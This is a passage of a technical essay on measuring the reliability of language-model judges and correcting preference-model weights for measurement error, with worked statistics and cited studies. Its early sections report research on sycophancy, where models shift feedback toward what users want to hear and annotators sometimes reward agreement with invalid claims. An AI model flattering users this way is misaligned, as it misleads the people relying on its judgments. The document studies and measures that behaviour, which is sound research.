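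Gaebler and colleagues scored this item in a way that should reduce the risk. The grader rewrote the prompt to remove the user's opinion, obtained a new answer, and scored how far the original response had moved towards what the user wanted to hear. A persuasive tone affects this comparison less than a direct grade, although chance differences in the new answer add random error. The model graded 86 of the 89 items directly, using worked examples, so those items are more exposed to the risk.

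Regularisation probably did not shrink Qwen's sycophancy weight, because the appendix describes a linear Plackett–Luce model fitted by maximum likelihood and mentions no penalty on large weights. Chance may have played a part, since each fit estimated 89 weights from about 800 rankings. Only 200 of those rankings came from the task designed to elicit sycophancy, in which a user says they like or dislike a piece of work and asks for feedback. The sycophancy weight also depends on the other items in the model, because it describes how sycophancy affects the ranking of responses that score equally on all of them.

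After Gaebler and colleagues added a penalty for sycophancy, the trained models still gave somewhat different feedback depending on what the user thought of the work. They attribute part of this to imprecise grading, since even a large penalty can favour a more sycophantic response if it happens to get a lower sycophancy score. They suggest averaging the scores from several grading passes, which would reduce chance errors but not mistakes the grader makes every time. The grader also ran at temperature zero, which makes its output nearly the same each time, so the passes would have to differ in some other way.

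A more direct test of shared error would be to have Qwen score Gemma's candidates, then refit the weights to Gemma's own rankings. If the weights changed a lot, that would suggest the original ones depended on the grader. Small changes would be reassuring, unless the two models share the same biases.

Errors in the preferences do less damage when the scores cannot reflect them. Gaebler and colleagues showed this by deliberately corrupting preferences. In one task, a model recommended one of two jobs to a person, where one job was held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They switched non-stereotypical preferences to stereotypical ones with a probability raised in steps from 0 to 1. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the language models trained with them. With the criterion-based reward, recommendations barely changed, because its items record whether a response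 treats people differently by gender but not which gender benefits.

### A consistent score of the wrong thing

A score can be perfectly reliable and still measure the wrong thing, like the earlier "coherence" score that rated how short the sentences were. If short sentences have a correlation of 0.3 with coherence, and annotators care only about coherence, the score's standardised weight in a regression on ratings is 0.3 times the weight an accurate coherence score would get. A reliability test would not detect this, because the scorer would give the same scores if it ran again. The weight labelled "coherence" could just as easily be large when annotators like short sentences and don't care about coherence.

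The first version of Gaebler and colleagues' sycophancy item had this problem. It checked for features such as praise, which a good poem deserves, so a positive weight might only have shown that the model gave higher scores to accurate feedback on good work. They replaced this item with the fresh-answer comparison because the comparison measures whether the user's opinion changed the verdict.

Validity is harder to judge when the criteria get their names after training. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the differences between the two responses in each preference pair. For each dataset they obtained 32 features, about four of them active in a typical pair. A language model named each feature from five pairs in which that feature was strongly active. In the LMArena data, for instance, a feature labelled "refuses user's request"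 lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, after controlling for length.

To test the feature names, Movva and colleagues had another language model pick which of two responses better fitted each name. They kept a feature if these choices had a statistically significant correlation with its activations across 300 new pairs. This test is easy to pass, because a correlation of about 0.18 is enough if their correction for multiple tests covers the 32 features of one dataset. A name can therefore pass while accounting for about 3% of the variation in its feature. Many names may fit far better, but a significant correlation alone does not show this.

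There is better evidence that the features as a group capture real reasons. In one dataset, some annotators explained their choices in writing. According to a language model, 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a short description rarely captures a feature fully and that the features may not cause people's choices. They recommend reading examples with a range of activations. Another check would be to score the responses on the written description and refit the head with those scores. A weight that persists after refitting is much better evidence about the named quality.

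A feature set can also lack a criterion altogether. Movva and colleagues removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers from their data, partly because the text embeddings they used probably don't encode correctness. If they had kept those questions, no feature would have measured correctness well, even if it strongly affected people's choices.

A feature's name can be imprecise, as with the one Zhang and colleagues labelled "calculations and programming". GPT-4o's longer explanation of this feature also mentions "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme". Of the three printed excerpts that activate it, one is about reusable code and the other two end with a boxed final answer. The feature could be responding to technical content or to the layout of a finished solution. Three excerpts are too few to tell which, and its positive weight would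 mean something quite different in each case.

### Is agreement the same as sycophancy?

Validity also matters for interpreting the earlier finding that annotators tend to prefer responses that agree with the user's beliefs. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, so even a perfectly accurate score for agreement could be a poor measure of sycophancy.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two by using a language model to judge whether each user claim was valid and to rate each response on a seven-step scale from strongly challenging the claim to explicitly endorsing it. On 299 examples, the model's judgments matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time. They applied the model to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which was collected from annotators in five countries.

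The more agreeable response was preferred more often than the less agreeable one in all three datasets, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were common, particularly in Community Alignment, where they made up 70% of comparisons. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response was preferred 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment.

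The gap also varied with the user's claim (in percentage points):

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | 15.1 | 11.5 | 3.1 |
| Contested, factual | 9.8 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

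A single weight on agreement would average over valid and invalid claims, both factual and moral. In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, annotators favoured agreement with valid factual claims but only slightly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. Part of the agreement effect in their regression may therefore have come from responses that were right to agree. In Chatbot Arena, however, the preference for agreement is strongest for invalid moral claims, as one would expect if users reward flattery.

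Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter users because annotators generally prefer agreement. That seems fair for Community Alignment and partly for HH-RLHF, but much less so for Chatbot Arena. The gaps are raw differences that don't control for length, accuracy or tone, so an agreeable response may have won because it was better in some other way. Random grading errors would also make the gaps too small. A head with separate criteria for agreement with valid claims and agreement with invalid ones would give more useful weights, provided the data contain enough invalid claims to estimate the second weight precisely.

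## How reliable criterion scores are

To correct a weight for random error, researchers need to know how much of the score's variance is error. They can't observe a response's true coherence, so they estimate this share by comparing several scores of the same response. The comparison detects only errors that differ between the scores, so an error common to all of them looks like a real property of the response.

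### What each comparison detects

In this table, a judge is a language model that scores responses.

| Scores compared | Errors detected | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge and prompt, run again | Chance variation in the judge's output | Mistakes the judge makes every time |
| Same judge, reworded prompt | Sensitivity to wording | Mistakes the judge makes under every wording |
| Different judge models | Mistakes particular to one model | Mistakes the models share |
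| Different human raters | Lapses of attention, differences in standards | Misjudgements the raters share |
| Judge and human | Mistakes of either one | Mistakes both make |

Generalizability theory, which comes from educational testing, divides the variance of scores among sources like these. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates it on simulated data, in which three models score 120 written requests five times with each of four wordings of the same rubric. Real differences between the requests account for 67.5% of the variance, and run-to-run variation for 6.7%. Another 17.2% arises because different models and wordings rank the requests differently. The rest comes from some models and wordings being stricter overall. This doesn't affect a criterion's weight, because it cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's.

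Criterion scores have a reliability of 0.93 when the same model and wording are used each time, because only run-to-run variation counts as error. The reliability falls to 0.74 when disagreements between models and between wordings also count. The lower figure is the relevant one for a claim about what people value, because a quirk of one model is also an error in measuring those values.

Even 0.74 is too high an estimate of reliability, because Kishore built a bias towards long responses into all three models, and the reliability calculation counted that bias as real differences between the requests. The bias appeared only when Kishore subtracted the human scores from the models' scores and found that the gap grew with response length.

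Comparing a judge with people has its own difficulty, because people also make errors. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the correlation between judge and human scores is

$$r_{JH} = \rho\sqrt{\lambda_J \lambda_H},$$

where $\lambda_J$ and $\lambda_H$ are the two reliabilities and $\rho$ is the correlation between what the judge and the humans each measure once random error is gone. If a single human rating has a reliability of 0.36, even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only 0.6. A low correlation with human ratings is therefore not enough to conclude that the judge is bad.

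### Judges that repeat themselves exactly

A developer can make a judge's scores almost perfectly repeatable by setting its temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable output. This hides random error without removing it. Suppose that at a normal temperature a judge scores two responses either 3 or 4 on each run, giving the first a 3 in 55% of runs and the second a 3 in 45%. Their average scores are 3.45 and 3.55. At temperature zero, the first always gets a 3 and the second always gets a 4, so the difference grows from 0.1 to a full point, and rerunning the judge would not reveal any error.

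In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of responses the same score in all three runs at temperature zero, and its run-to-run reliability was 0.977. But agreement between the study's two judges was 0.627.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open-weight models judge whether summaries were faithful to their source texts. Switching off random sampling did not make the models more accurate. Qwen 3, the best of them, matched human labels 79.4% of the time in an average sampled run and 79.2% without sampling. Taking the majority verdict of three sampled runs raised its accuracy to 80.6% and also improved the other two models' accuracy.

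Stored replies can make a judge look more consistent than it is. When Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, first repeated the same requests, the service returned copies of earlier replies 99.8% of the time, so run-to-run error appeared to be zero. Setting the temperature to zero can reduce variation without eliminating it. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4.1-mini to choose between the same two responses many times. At temperature zero, 7.9% of its choices differed from its usual choice for that pair, compared with 13.9% at the default temperature.

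### Agreement is not always reliability

Researchers often report how frequently two raters agree, but raters can agree by chance. If each rater calls 95% of responses coherent, they will agree 90.5% of the time even if they assign the labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. With 95% observed agreement in this example, kappa is only 0.47. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, give a more extreme case. Two Gemini models agreed on 75% of their choices, but kappa was exactly zero because one of them had picked option A every time.

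Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores, and it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

The formulas for fitted weights use the share of a score's variance that comes from true differences. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates this share directly. Some versions of the ICC count differences in raters' overall strictness as error, while others ignore them. The versions that ignore them suit preference weights better, because strictness cancels when one response's score is subtracted from another's.

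Kappa can replace the ICC if it weights each disagreement by its squared size, and so can alpha if it treats the scores as points on a numerical scale. Both also count differences in strictness as error, so the raters should be about equally strict. Ordinary kappa is a poor substitute on a scale from 0 to 4 because it counts a 3 against a 4 as the same disagreement as a 0 against a 4. All of these statistics overstate reliability if the raters make the same mistakes.

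Internal consistency measures whether the items on a checklist tend to go together, so it can be low even when the judge is reliable. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. The model's total scores correlated at 0.92 with the correct totals, so someone who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would badly underestimate it.

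### Averaging several scores

Averaging several scores of a response leaves its true value unchanged and cancels some of the random error. If $k$ scores have equal reliability $\lambda$ and independent errors, averaging divides the error variance by $k$. The reliability of the mean is then

$$\lambda_k = \frac{k\lambda}{1 + (k-1)\lambda}.$$

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k scores as kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of a single score. If r is 0.43, which was the agreement between HelpSteer2's annotators on coherence, the mean of three coherence scores has a reliability of 1.29/1.86, or about 0.69, and the mean of five has 2.15/2.72, or about 0.79. Reaching 0.9 takes 12 scores. If a head uses the mean of three scores as its input, the relevant reliability is 0.69, not 0.43.

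Reports sometimes give the reliability of both a single score and the mean of several. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The ICC was 0.748 for one score and 0.937 for the mean of five. The second figure follows from the first by the Spearman-Brown formula, so it is not separate evidence that the errors were independent.

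Averaging more scores does not remove the errors they share. Suppose true differences make up 43% of a score's variance, an error that recurs in every run makes up 20%, and independent error makes up 37%. A researcher who compared runs would estimate a reliability of 0.63 for one score and 0.89 for the mean of five. The correct figures are 0.43 and 0.61, and averaging more runs could not raise the reliability above 0.43/0.63, or 0.68.

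Using different models helps only with errors that the models don't share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The first three columns of numbers below are average correlations between individual scorers. The last column is an estimate, from the formula for $r_{JH}$, of how closely the average score from a very large panel of such judges would match that from a very large panel of such people.

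| Criterion | Two judges | Two humans | Judge and human | Two very large panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agree with each other as much as the humans do, but much of what they agree on is not what the humans are rating. Adding more judges would make the average more stable but would not close that gap. Clearer instructions may not close it either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that rewriting the contested parts of a rubric increased judges' agreement with each other but not with people.

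Averaging can reduce accuracy when it removes one of two biases that had been offsetting each other. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with human labels 48.3% of the time. Averaging their verdicts over both orders of presentation removed the effect of position but lowered agreement to 45.6%, because position bias had been partly offsetting a bias towards longer answers.

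### Subjective and checkable criteria

The most relevant measurements use the same five criteria as HelpSteer2. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) ran seven judges at temperature zero with an original prompt and three versions slightly altered with typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They fitted a model that gives each response one underlying quality and estimated how much of the variance in that quality was real rather than due to uncertainty.

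| Criterion | Lowest of seven judges | GPT-4o | Highest of seven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Verbosity | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Helpfulness | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Correctness | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Coherence | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Coherence has the lowest reliability for every judge, so random error probably shrinks its weight more than the others. But the difference in reliability is too small to explain a coherence weight that is a tenth of the correctness weight. With GPT-4o's figures and standardised, uncorrelated scores, two equally valued criteria would get weights only 6% apart. In preference pairs, where a head uses score differences, the gap would grow to about 30% if the two responses' scores correlate at 0.5 on both criteria. These reliabilities are probably too high, because the four versions of the prompt differed so little that most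 of a judge's mistakes would recur in all of them.

Other studies mostly find better agreement on criteria that a scorer can check. The strongest result for these criteria is in *SLR-Eval* (2026), where language models judged whether software specifications met requirements. Across 39,698 response-requirement pairs, each judged nine times, a multi-rater version of kappa was 0.836. On a subset of 852 verdicts, kappa was 0.75 between two people and averaged 0.74 between a single model judgment and a person.

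In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, Cochran (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the same 26 answers on several criteria. The two models' agreement (ICC) was 0.81 on how well an answer connected different papers, which the rubric defined in countable terms, and 0.04 on how well the answer was grounded in its sources overall. The vagueness of the groundedness criterion may not be the only reason for the low agreement. Gemini gave nearly every answer close to 10 out of 10 for groundedness, which left little variation for GPT-5.4's scores to match.

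Scores on subjective criteria can have low reliability even when averaged across several models. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), three models scored 1,023 pieces of creative work on qualities such as usefulness and how well the combined ideas fitted together. The mean of the three scores had a reliability of 0.48 to 0.67, depending on which quality was scored. The Spearman–Brown formula implies that a single model's score would have a reliability of only about 0.24 to 0.40.

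People also disagree about such qualities. When three people rated interpretive answers in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), a single rating had a reliability of 0.49 to 0.55. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated an alpha for agreement among the experts who rated news summaries in SummEval, and got 0.80 for factual consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. *BenGER* (2026) found that a language model grading a German law exam agreed with human graders most on the dimensions with structured criteria and least on presentation and form.

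*A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) reports an ICC of −0.04 between human ratings of coherence, meaning that two ratings of the same dialogue were no closer than ratings of different ones. But this estimate comes from only 12 dialogues. Their average human ratings also correlated at 0.76 with a language model's scores, which would be nearly impossible in a large sample if the human ratings were pure noise.

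The general pattern has exceptions. In Choi and colleagues' results for SummEval, factual consistency was less reliable than fluency for most of the judges, with values as low as 0.55. A criterion that is checkable in principle can still be hard for a model to check, or the responses can differ too little on it for the scores to be reliable.

### The same scorer on different responses

Choi and colleagues found that the same seven judges had reliabilities of 0.40 to 0.68 for coherence on HelpSteer2 but 0.84 to 0.94 on SummEval. The prompts differed, but so did the responses, and nearly all of the HelpSteer2 responses were coherent.

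As with the diet questionnaire, errors of the same size reduce reliability more when the true scores vary less. Even an accurate coherence scorer therefore has low reliability if every response is coherent.

For this reason, Zhu objects to Choi and colleagues' view that a model with a reliability below 0.7 lacks the basic ability to judge. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% had an internal consistency from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality. Low reliability is still a problem for anyone interpreting weights from those responses, even if the judge did not cause it.

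Criterion scores are likely to become less reliable as the language models being scored improve. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash checked the output of three research systems against the same criteria. The two judges' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65 for the weakest system and 0.40 for the top-ranked one. Yagubyan chose pairs of good responses, with average scores above 9 out of 10, and found that a single score from GPT-4o-mini had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan calls this a stress test, but preference datasets can contain many pairs that are just as close in quality.

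A researcher who has a reliability figure from other responses can sometimes reuse the error variance instead. If the error variance is 0.09 and the scores in the new dataset have a variance of 0.15, their reliability is 1 − 0.09/0.15, or 0.4. This assumes that the scorer makes errors of the same size on both sets, which may not be true near the top of the scale.

### A protocol for measuring the error

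A January 2026 paper by Camuffo and colleagues sets out a "variance-aware" protocol for scoring text with language models. It sorts the causes of unstable scores into five groups: a vague criterion, the wording and layout of the prompt, the tendencies of the particular model, how software extracts a score from the model's output, and how researchers combine scores or whether they let model versions change.

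In their experiments, rewording a question without changing its meaning moved the results by up to 28 percentage points. Asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of a founder moved them by 85 points, though that is arguably a different question rather than a measurement error. All the experiments compared the same two business descriptions, so they don't establish how large the shifts usually are.

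For scores on several criteria, the protocol recommends the following steps:

1. Define each criterion and give examples for every point on the scale.
2. Write three to five wordings of the prompt with the same meaning.
3. Run each wording 10 to 15 times with random sampling on, preferably on two unrelated models. The minimum is five runs on one model.
4. Standardise the scores within each wording. Combine them across runs using a median or trimmed mean, then across wordings, then across models.
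5. Report an ICC or weighted kappa for each criterion.
6. Record the model version, and rescore a fixed set of texts whenever it changes.

The protocol may use too many repeated runs. With the variances from Kishore's simulation, the minimum of three wordings and five runs on one model takes 15 calls per response and gives a reliability of 0.84, while one call to each of three models gives 0.87. Three wordings with ten runs on two models give 0.91 in 60 calls, but two wordings with one run on three models give the same reliability in six. Real judges may have different variances, so a small pilot is worth running before choosing how many wordings, runs and models to use.

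An interpretable head uses the difference in scores between two responses to the same prompt, so the reliability estimate should be for that difference. A researcher can randomise which response comes first in each pair, score both responses with two different models, subtract one score from the other for each model, and correlate the two sets of differences. If the models are about equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, this correlation estimates the reliability of the score difference on the pairs used to fit the weights.

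## Correcting weights when reliability is known

A reliability estimate makes it possible to estimate the underlying weight from the fitted one. The reliability estimate has to come from outside the preference data, as *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* notes. The usual corrections all assume classical error, but they differ in how they handle several criteria at once and in how well they work on choice data.

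### Dividing by the reliabilities

Spearman's correction applies to correlations. If two scores have reliabilities $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and an observed correlation $r$, the correlation between the true values is

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\lambda_1 \lambda_2}}.$$

Random error doesn't change the covariance of the two scores, but it inflates their standard deviations. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities removes that inflation. For example, an observed correlation of 0.3 with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.72 becomes 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The formula is correct only if the errors in the two scores are unrelated to each other.

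HelpSteer2 has the figures needed to try this correction. Wang and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with quadratic weighted kappa, which can stand in for the reliability of a single rater. Most of the published ratings are averages of three annotators' scores, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of that average from the single-rater figure.

| Criterion | Kappa | Reliability of the average | Correlation with helpfulness | Corrected correlation |
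|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.791 | 0.92 | – | – |
| Correctness | 0.793 | 0.92 | 0.943 | 1.03 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.69 | 0.498 | 0.62 |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.69 | 0.181 | 0.23 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.78 | 0.060 | 0.07 |

On these figures, random error explains only a small part of the gap between coherence and correctness, and almost none of the gap between verbosity and the other criteria.

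The corrected value for correctness is above 1, which is impossible, probably because of the halo effect mentioned earlier. Another possible explanation is that the reported kappas are too low, but the true kappas would have to be about 0.85 to bring the value down to 1, and the way Wang and colleagues selected ratings probably made the reported ones too high. Even if the two qualities were perfectly correlated, the errors in their averages would need a correlation of about 0.29 to produce the observed correlation of 0.943.

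### Agreement after filtering

Wang and colleagues collected up to five ratings per response and kept the three that agreed most. They then dropped about 10% of the samples because the annotators still differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness. If five careless annotators gave a response 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, keeping 3, 3 and 4 would make them appear to nearly agree.

Kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 and then to 0.791. Kappa for coherence rose from 0.169 to 0.387 and then to 0.428. Some of this improvement was real, since Wang and colleagues also clarified the guidelines and removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. The published figures don't separate the real improvement from the effect of selection.

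*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an extension of the dataset, gives an idea of how much selection can raise agreement without anyone repeating a comparison. It released direct comparisons of the same pairs of responses, on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". The raw comparisons had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping the three most similar comparisons of each pair, and discarding pairs on which even those three were far apart, raised it to 0.843. Then discarding pairs with an average preference of zero raised it to 0.878.

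The filtering helped training. When the researchers restored the discarded pairs and used all the annotations, their reward model's RewardBench score fell from 93.7 to 92.3. But a kappa calculated after filtering is a poor guide to how far the average of the remaining annotations is from the true value, so it is a poor input for Spearman's formula.

The choice of kappas matters more for coherence than for verbosity. With the kappas from the initial collection, coherence would have a corrected correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.62. Those kappas are surely too low for the final data, but the true correlation could be somewhat above 0.62. Verbosity would have only 0.09, so its correlation is small whichever kappas one uses.

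### What the HelpSteer2 correlations leave open

Coherence has an average rating of 3.64 out of 4, and errors that close to the top of the scale aren't strictly classical. Spearman's formula also doesn't correct for the narrow spread of the ratings. It estimates the correlation that perfect ratings of *these* responses would have, and a set with more muddled responses would probably give a higher correlation.

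Annotators may have considered verbosity despite its low figure. For the preference extension, they also explained their choices in writing. According to a language model that checked these explanations, 61% discussed correctness, 30% coherence, 24% verbosity and 8% complexity. Annotators who dislike both rambling and curt answers would mention verbosity often and still produce a correlation near zero.

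A criterion's correlation with helpfulness can also differ from its weight. Longer answers might gain from being more complete and lose from being wordy, with little net effect. Wang and colleagues chose their reward weights for accuracy on RewardBench, so those weights don't settle the matter. For the same 70-billion-parameter model, they also report a set of five weights from such a search. Verbosity gets −0.4 in that set, although its correlation with helpfulness is slightly positive.

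Calculating fitted weights would require the correlations among the criteria, which anyone could compute from the public dataset. The corrected correlation of 1.03 between helpfulness and correctness would still be a problem, because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Rounding it down to 1 would make true helpfulness and true correctness the same quantity, which would force the weight of coherence to zero regardless of how much coherence mattered to the annotators.

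For the direct comparisons, annotators had to prioritize instruction-following, then correctness, then formatting, and finally clarity. A low weight on coherence in those data would also partly reflect these guidelines, even after a perfect correction for unreliability.

### Subtracting the error from the covariance matrix

When criteria are correlated, dividing each weight by its reliability gives the wrong answer. In the earlier example, the correctness score has a reliability of 0.5, length is counted exactly, their true correlation is 0.6, and annotators care only about correctness. The fitted weights are 0.39 for correctness and 0.37 for length, but the correct weights are 1 and 0. Dividing by reliability raises the correctness weight only to 0.78 and leaves the length weight at 0.37.

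The matrix correction fixes both weights at once. Write $S$ for the covariance matrix of the measured scores, $\Sigma_u$ for that of their errors, and $c$ for the list of covariances between each score and the rating. Classical error inflates $S$ but not $c$, so the researcher subtracts the error and solves for the weights again:

$$\hat\beta = (S - \Sigma_u)^{-1} c.$$

In the example, the measured correctness score has a variance of 2, of which 1 is error. The correction is

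$$\begin{pmatrix} 2-1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

*Measurement error adjustment in essential fatty acid intake* applies the same kind of subtraction to dietary data, using an error matrix estimated from repeated measurements.

The result depends heavily on the assumed reliability. Here it is for the same data, in which the true reliability is 0.5:

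| Assumed reliability | Weight of correctness | Weight of length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no correction) | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.45 | −0.27 |

Someone who slightly underestimates the scorer's reliability will conclude that people dislike long answers. If the assumed reliability is below 0.18, the subtraction leaves a matrix that no real data could have.

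The error matrix must also include the covariances between errors, and omitting them can be worse than not correcting at all. In the earlier halo example, correctness and coherence had underlying weights of 1.0 and 0.4, and an error correlation of 0.3 gave uncorrected weights of 0.50 and 0.28. Subtracting only the error variances gives 1.79 and −0.61, because this treats the correlation between the grader's errors as correlation between the true qualities, and the regression overcorrects for it. With an error correlation of 0.6, the same procedure implies a correlation of 1.2 between the true qualities, a more extreme form of the problem with correctness in HelpSteer2.

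### Regression calibration

Regression calibration replaces each score with the best estimate of its true value. The researcher then fits the head to these estimates as usual, instead of correcting the weights afterwards. With one criterion, this moves each score towards the average. If the average is 3 and the reliability is 0.5, a score of 4 becomes 3.5. With several criteria, the estimate for each one uses all the measured scores, including those measured without error, such as length.

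Regression calibration in effect turns classical error into Berkson error, which leaves a linear regression's weights unbiased. In linear regression it gives the same weights as the matrix correction, but its second step can fit any model, including a Bradley–Terry head. For preference pairs, the calibration has to use the reliability of the score difference.

*Measurement error as a missing data problem* (2019) points out that the method assumes errors in the scores carry no information about the preference once the true values are known. This assumption fails if one language model both scores the criteria and picks the winner. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* adds that the calibration step should include all the important covariates, and that the relation it estimates should be linear, with constant scatter around the line. Linearity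 and constant scatter are doubtful for ratings that cluster near the top of a scale.

For choices, regression calibration is only approximate. According to *Measurement error and precision medicine* (2019), it is reasonable for predicting probabilities in a logistic model if the weights and the leftover uncertainty about the true values are not too large. Under the earlier formula for choices, with a reliability of 0.5 and a true difference with a variance of 1, the corrected weight is 0.49 when the underlying weight is 0.5, but only 1.53 when the underlying weight is 2.

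A researcher with a single criterion can undo most of this remaining shrinkage. If $g$ is the weight after calibration, solving the earlier formula for $\beta$ gives

$$\beta \approx \frac{g}{\sqrt{1 - c^2 g^2 (1-\lambda)\,\text{Var}(x)}},$$

with $c^2 \approx 0.35$ as before. This turns 1.53 back into 2. As before, this shrinkage hardly affects comparisons between criteria.

### Wider intervals

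Correction removes bias but makes the estimate less precise. Suppose coherence has a fitted weight of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.04, and the score's reliability is 0.4. Dividing both by 0.4 gives a weight of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.10. The weight is still 2.5 standard errors from zero, so dividing by a known reliability can't make an insignificant weight significant. If the reliability is an estimate with a standard error of 0.1, the standard error of the corrected weight grows to about 0.12. It can grow by more with several correlated criteria, because their true scores are more strongly correlated than their noisy ones.

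Linda Nab and Rolf Groenwold give a medical example in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*. In a national survey, each extra gram of reported sodium intake was associated with 1.04 times the odds of high blood pressure (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). Reported intake had a reliability of 0.4. Regression calibration raised the estimate to 1.12 and widened the interval to 0.99 to 1.27.

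In small samples, the precision lost by correcting a weight can outweigh the reduction in bias. When Nab and Groenwold simulated studies with 125 observations and a reliability of 0.625, the mean squared error was 0.026 for the corrected estimates and 0.015 for the uncorrected ones.

For a small weight, the upper end of the corrected interval is the most useful number. In the coherence example, if the reliability is known, correction changes the interval from 0.02–0.18 to 0.05–0.45. If a weight of 0.45 would count as important, we can't conclude from these data that coherence is unimportant.

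### SIMEX

In simulation extrapolation (SIMEX), the researcher adds artificial noise to the scores, refits the model, and repeats this with increasing amounts of noise. The weight shrinks along a curve as the noise increases, and extending that curve back to zero total noise gives an estimate of the corrected weight.

In the version that Nab and Groenwold describe, the added noise usually has 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the variance of the original error. The researcher creates 100 noisy copies of the data at each level and averages the weights. Since the original scores already contain error before any noise is added, the no-error point is at −1 times the original error variance on this scale.

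If the underlying weight is 1 and the reliability is 0.5, the fitted weight is 0.50 with no added noise and falls to 0.40, 0.33, 0.29 and 0.25 as more noise is added. A quadratic curve through these five points, extended back to zero measurement error, reaches 0.75. This is still a quarter too low, because the real curve bends upwards more steeply than a quadratic. A straight line would reach only 0.60. *Measurement Error in Nutritional Epidemiology* (2020) also prefers quadratic to linear extrapolation, and notes that SIMEX gets the right answer in large samples if the curve has exactly the right form and the error variance is known.

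The shortfall grows as scores get noisier. With the same quadratic, an underlying weight of 1 is estimated as 0.97 when reliability is 0.8 but as only 0.49 when it is 0.3.

Nab and Groenwold found the same pattern in their simulations. Across their scenarios, the median bias was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19% for SIMEX. SIMEX's confidence intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time, but they typically did so 85% of the time. With 10,000 observations, they did so only about half the time, because a larger sample narrows the interval around the wrong value. Nab and Groenwold recommend regression calibration for this kind of analysis.

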